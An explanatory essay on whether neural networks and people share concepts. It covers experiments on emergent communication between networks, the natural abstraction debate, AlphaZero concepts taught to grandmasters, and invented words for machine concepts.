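New networks learned an existing code easily. Mahaut and colleagues trained only the new network's communication layers as it communicated with the established networks. With 64 numbers per message, every new network reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. Four more designs, not used in the earlier experiments, exceeded 95 per cent after one pass through the training data.

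However, these networks had a lot in common. Five of the seven had learned to predict the same human labels for the same collection of photographs. A sixth had learned from human labels for another collection, and the seventh had trained on the first collection without labels. The experiment shows that differences in design can be overcome when people have chosen the networks' training images and, in most cases, the categories used to label them.

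Garcia, Clouse and Butler (2022), in *Disentangling Categorization in Multi-agent Emergent Communication*, made the networks' concepts differ more directly. One type of network was an ordinary image-recognition network. Another described each picture by its resemblance to 100 learned image patches, such as parts of objects in the training pictures. The third had ten internal directions, each of which its training had aligned with one human-defined category. The messages consisted of discrete symbols. The table shows some of the results for kinds of object that the networks had not trained on:

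| Sender | Receiver | Success | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories | Ten categories | 86% | 0.38 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 77% | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | Image patches | 75% | 0.32 |
| Image patches | Image patches | 68% | 0.40 |
| Image patches | Ten categories | 33% | 0.45 |

The last pair had the most systematic messages and the least success. Garcia and colleagues conclude that a mismatch can cut accuracy by up to 40 per cent while encouraging compositional structure, but the evidence that it encourages such structure is thin. When the sender used image patches, changing the receiver raised topographic similarity from 0.40 to 0.45, well within the variation between runs. They also measured similarity by the sender's own activations, so a high score means that the messages closely followed the sender's concepts. Those concepts were apparently of little use to a receiver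 that divided up the world differently.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why mismatched pairs did so much better in the first. Long lists of continuous numbers leave more room to adapt to a partner than a few symbols do, and the networks in the first study may have had more similar concepts.

### The reader as an overhearer

A person who reads messages between two machines is an overhearer. In the experiments with human speakers that Hawkins and colleagues review, overhearers who had missed the early rounds often couldn't understand the final short descriptions, even though they spoke the same language and could see the same figures. An overhearer can't ask for clarification, and the speaker designs the message for somebody else.

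If two networks communicate successfully, the message carries information that the receiver can use, and some mapping exists from the sender's activations to the receiver's. If a third network can also learn the code, the code doesn't depend on a quirk of the original pair. None of this requires the code to follow human categories, as the pairs of networks that resembled each other more than they resembled their input have already shown.

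A newcomer network also learns under conditions that no person could match. In the experiment by Mahaut and colleagues, it trained on 45,000 photographs and could adjust thousands or even millions of weights after every batch of games. A protocol that such a network learns easily may therefore be far too hard for a person to work out by hand in a few hours.

Mahaut and colleagues looked for readable categories in the messages. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents each message as a few active features out of 1,024, and examined the images that best matched each feature. The images for one feature showed black dogs on white backgrounds. The dogs were of several breeds, and one image was a drawing, so the feature seemed to represent a fairly abstract idea.

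Mahaut and colleagues then looked for the messages closest to the same feature in other collections of photographs. Among photographs of places, the matches mostly showed dark things on a white background, such as killer whales or people in black clothes against snow, and none showed a dog. Among photographs of celebrities, the matches mostly had dark backgrounds or dark skin. A reader who had recorded the feature as "black dog" in the dictionary would have predicted these cases wrongly. The researchers suggest that the feature combined simpler properties that happened to occur together in the original photographs. They judged the features' meanings on their own and did not test whether other people could use them.

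### Whether concepts converge anyway

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope that a person and a machine might share concepts without ever having talked. An abstraction is a short summary of a system that keeps only what matters for predicting other things. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the positions and speeds of countless molecules. The hypothesis is that the world has a limited set of such summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will end up using them.

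*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* gives a mathematical reason why this might happen. Two learners each sort things into categories, and three conditions hold:

- The learners agree about how likely any new observation is.
- Once the category is known, the separate features of a thing give no further information about one another.
- The category can be worked out even if any one feature is hidden.

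Each learner's category then determines the other's. To sketch the argument, suppose the second learner's category could vary while the first's stayed the same. Because the second category can be worked out even if any one feature is missing, its variation would show up in several features at once. Those features would then carry information about one another even when the first category was known, which contradicts the second condition.

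In a world of apples and lemons, "apple" comes close to meeting these conditions. Colour, shape, smell and taste all help identify an apple, so it can usually still be recognised when one of them is hidden. No category in the four-object game meets the conditions. Colour fails because only one feature reveals it, and the mixed split fails because hiding either feature leaves no clue. The theory therefore predicts agreement only for categories that have many independent signs.

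*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* includes a small test that runs the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on a standard set of about 150 irises, each described by four measurements. Together, the approximations in the theory allowed up to 0.44 bits of uncertainty about one run's categories given the other's. The actual figure was 0.22 bits, out of about 1.57. The result agrees with the theory, but the two "learners" were the same program, given the same four measurements of the same flowers. The paper describes its model as a toy that is nowhere near rich enough for most everyday words.

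The hardest question is how to choose the measurements. The mathematics doesn't depend on the units in which a learner records a feature, but it does depend on how the learner divides the world into features. The proposal is to assume that different learners will at least agree about which things are close together in space and time, in the hope that everything else can be built on that.

*Abstractions are not Natural* counters that learners agree on categories mainly because they are alike. Each of its examples changes one aspect of the learner. A learner with a black-and-white camera has no category for blue, and someone who has never come across a laptop has none for laptops. A program with unlimited memory can store the right action for every situation and may need no categories.

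The most interesting case is a hypothetical pair of programs that differ only in their goals. Each can turn the pixels of a six-by-six grid black or white, and both have the same senses and memory. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other earns points for a white border around a black square. The essay predicts that the first will form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "middle". Nobody ran this as an experiment, though it would be easy to do.

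The essay argues that if all these things have to match before concepts do, the hypothesis nearly reduces to the claim that identical learners form identical concepts. A defender of the hypothesis replied that learners need roughly the same environment, but not the same senses or goals. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but found those concepts useful once their abilities had grown enough. On this view, a narrow program may use only some of the natural abstractions, while a capable general-purpose one will need nearly all of them. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable learners with different goals or constraints failed to converge on the same concepts.

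Another reply was that if both programs played on the same grid, each would need the other's categories to predict what the other would do. A person studying a network is in a similar position. According to the essay, people can learn another creature's categories, as researchers did with the dances honeybees use to signal where food is, but this took years of deliberate study.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between the two. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately into similar shapes because both animals had to swim fast. That similarity depends on having a backbone, and squid, which also had to swim fast, evolved a very different body. Learners would likewise converge when they have similar data, pressures and limits, and could diverge when any of these differ.

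| View | Why learners agree when they do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | The world has a limited set of cheap and accurate summaries | Capable learners in one environment that settle on different concepts |
| Dependence on the observer | The learners have similar senses, limits and goals | Concepts that survive large changes in all of these |
| Convergent abstraction | Similar learners face similar data and pressures | Similar learners under similar pressures that regularly disagree |

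The best evidence for the middle position comes from adversarial images. An ordinary image classifier and a person agree about nearly all photographs of apples. But if someone adds a faint pattern, barely visible to a person, to one of these photographs, the classifier will label the photograph a toaster with high confidence. The two categories match on ordinary photographs, but a deliberate search readily finds cases where they differ.

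The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Those classifiers were harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. Changing the networks' design had therefore brought their categories closer to ours, although the photographs still depicted the same world. We would expect this if convergence depends on the learner. It doesn't refute the stronger hypothesis, because its defenders could say that the first classifiers were too narrow or too weak to find the natural categories.

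The newcomers in Mahaut and colleagues' experiment progressed easily, which fits all three views, since those networks had similar data and goals. A test to distinguish the views would need capable learners with the same environment but very different goals, and the experiments with mixed pairs have not provided such a test.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If a machine has a concept that people lack, they may still be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They proceeded in four steps:

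1. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent concepts behind its plans. For each candidate, they chose the direction v with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, that still fitted the examples of the concept. This favours directions that use few of the network's activations.
2. They kept only concepts that carried information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
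3. They tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples, and discarded concepts that did not help it.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one gave them a name or a verbal explanation for any concept.

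| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster was tested on few puzzles. The totals that Schut and colleagues give imply 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain could have come from general familiarity with AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the last stage. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied.

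Results differed between concepts. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, often through moves that go against the usual advice, such as advancing a pawn in front of one's own king. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in none of four puzzles before training and in two of four afterwards. Another concept put space and activity ahead of regaining a lost pawn. A grandmaster who studied it found the right move in a puzzle before training but missed the right move in another afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then rejected it, which Schut and colleagues attribute to their preference for more familiar strategies.

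Despite these weaknesses, this is one of the few experiments to test readability directly, by asking people to apply a machine's concept to new cases. The results suggest that people can partly learn a concept they have no word for. But the grandmasters and AlphaZero already shared a board, a set of rules and the aim of winning, and the grandmasters had decades of experience with the positions in which the concepts applied. Most people would learn nothing from the same puzzles, and if a network's task had no human experts, there would be no comparable group to whom its concepts could be taught.

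In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, so forcing a machine's concepts into existing words will misrepresent them. A new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. People could use such words to teach human concepts to machines or to learn concepts from them.

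In one demonstration, researchers taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already had both ideas, so the demonstration shows only that people can teach concepts to machines. Teaching a machine's concepts to people is harder, because a person can't learn a word by having its numerical representation adjusted.

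A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), made some progress on this. The researchers gave a model a new word by training only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and then asked the model to explain the word in English. To check an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect on the model's behaviour. Some explanations passed this test even though they contained words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. Such an explanation can instruct the model without defining the word for people, so a test on the model alone can't show that a human reader has understood the word. The experiment with grandmasters tested people, and a full test of a new word would have to test both people and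 the model.

### Learners with and without human text

A language model trained on human text has learned which words people use together, which distinctions they make, and how they correct one another in writing. This gives it some of the common ground with people that a network trained without human data lacks. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that any learner in our physical world will arrive at arithmetic and a rough notion of objects. It predicts categories such as solid objects, liquids and containers in learners that also live at a scale similar to ours and act in similar surroundings, and concepts such as money, smiles and promises mainly in learners that study the Earth or train on human data.

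A language model inherits only part of people's common ground from text. Its training text records other people correcting misunderstandings, but the model has no history with the particular person reading its output. The text also describes hunger and cold, but the model lacks the needs behind those descriptions. Because its English is fluent, a reader can easily assume a shared understanding that may not exist. When two people use the word "square", each has good reason to think that the other's category matches, because they have similar eyes and have both had their mistakes corrected. When a model uses the word, its training on text supports that assumption for ordinary cases but gives less support for unusual ones. Training can also weaken the link between words and their meanings, as in the autoencoders that began with false descriptions and kept producing them.

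*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this worry to moral concepts. A model's idea of "good" may agree with ours in nearly every conversation, as its idea of an apple does in nearly every photograph, and still differ from ours when a powerful process optimises for it. One commenter doubted that different kinds of agents would converge on the same abstraction of "good". The author does not claim to know whether they would.

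Wu and Xiao study agents that start with no language, because a language model that writes "I" may only be repeating a pattern in the human text it was trained on. They hope that any reference an agent makes to itself will instead come from the task. They describe the agents' exposure to human influence as minimal rather than absent, because people still designed the environment, the network and the reward.

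These agents are hard to interpret for the same reason they are useful for research. Wu and Xiao note that the agents' codes are not designed for human readers, and suggest methods that depend on the size of the system. In a small system, researchers can remove or alter one part at a time and observe the effect. In a larger one, a language model could study examples and propose a description in English. For the largest, researchers could train a translation model on the agents' messages. They warn that a system between these extremes can be too complicated for experiments on its parts, yet produce too little regular data to train a translator. They also leave open whether agents that develop a language from nothing would ever arrive at concepts equivalent to those of models that learn from human text.
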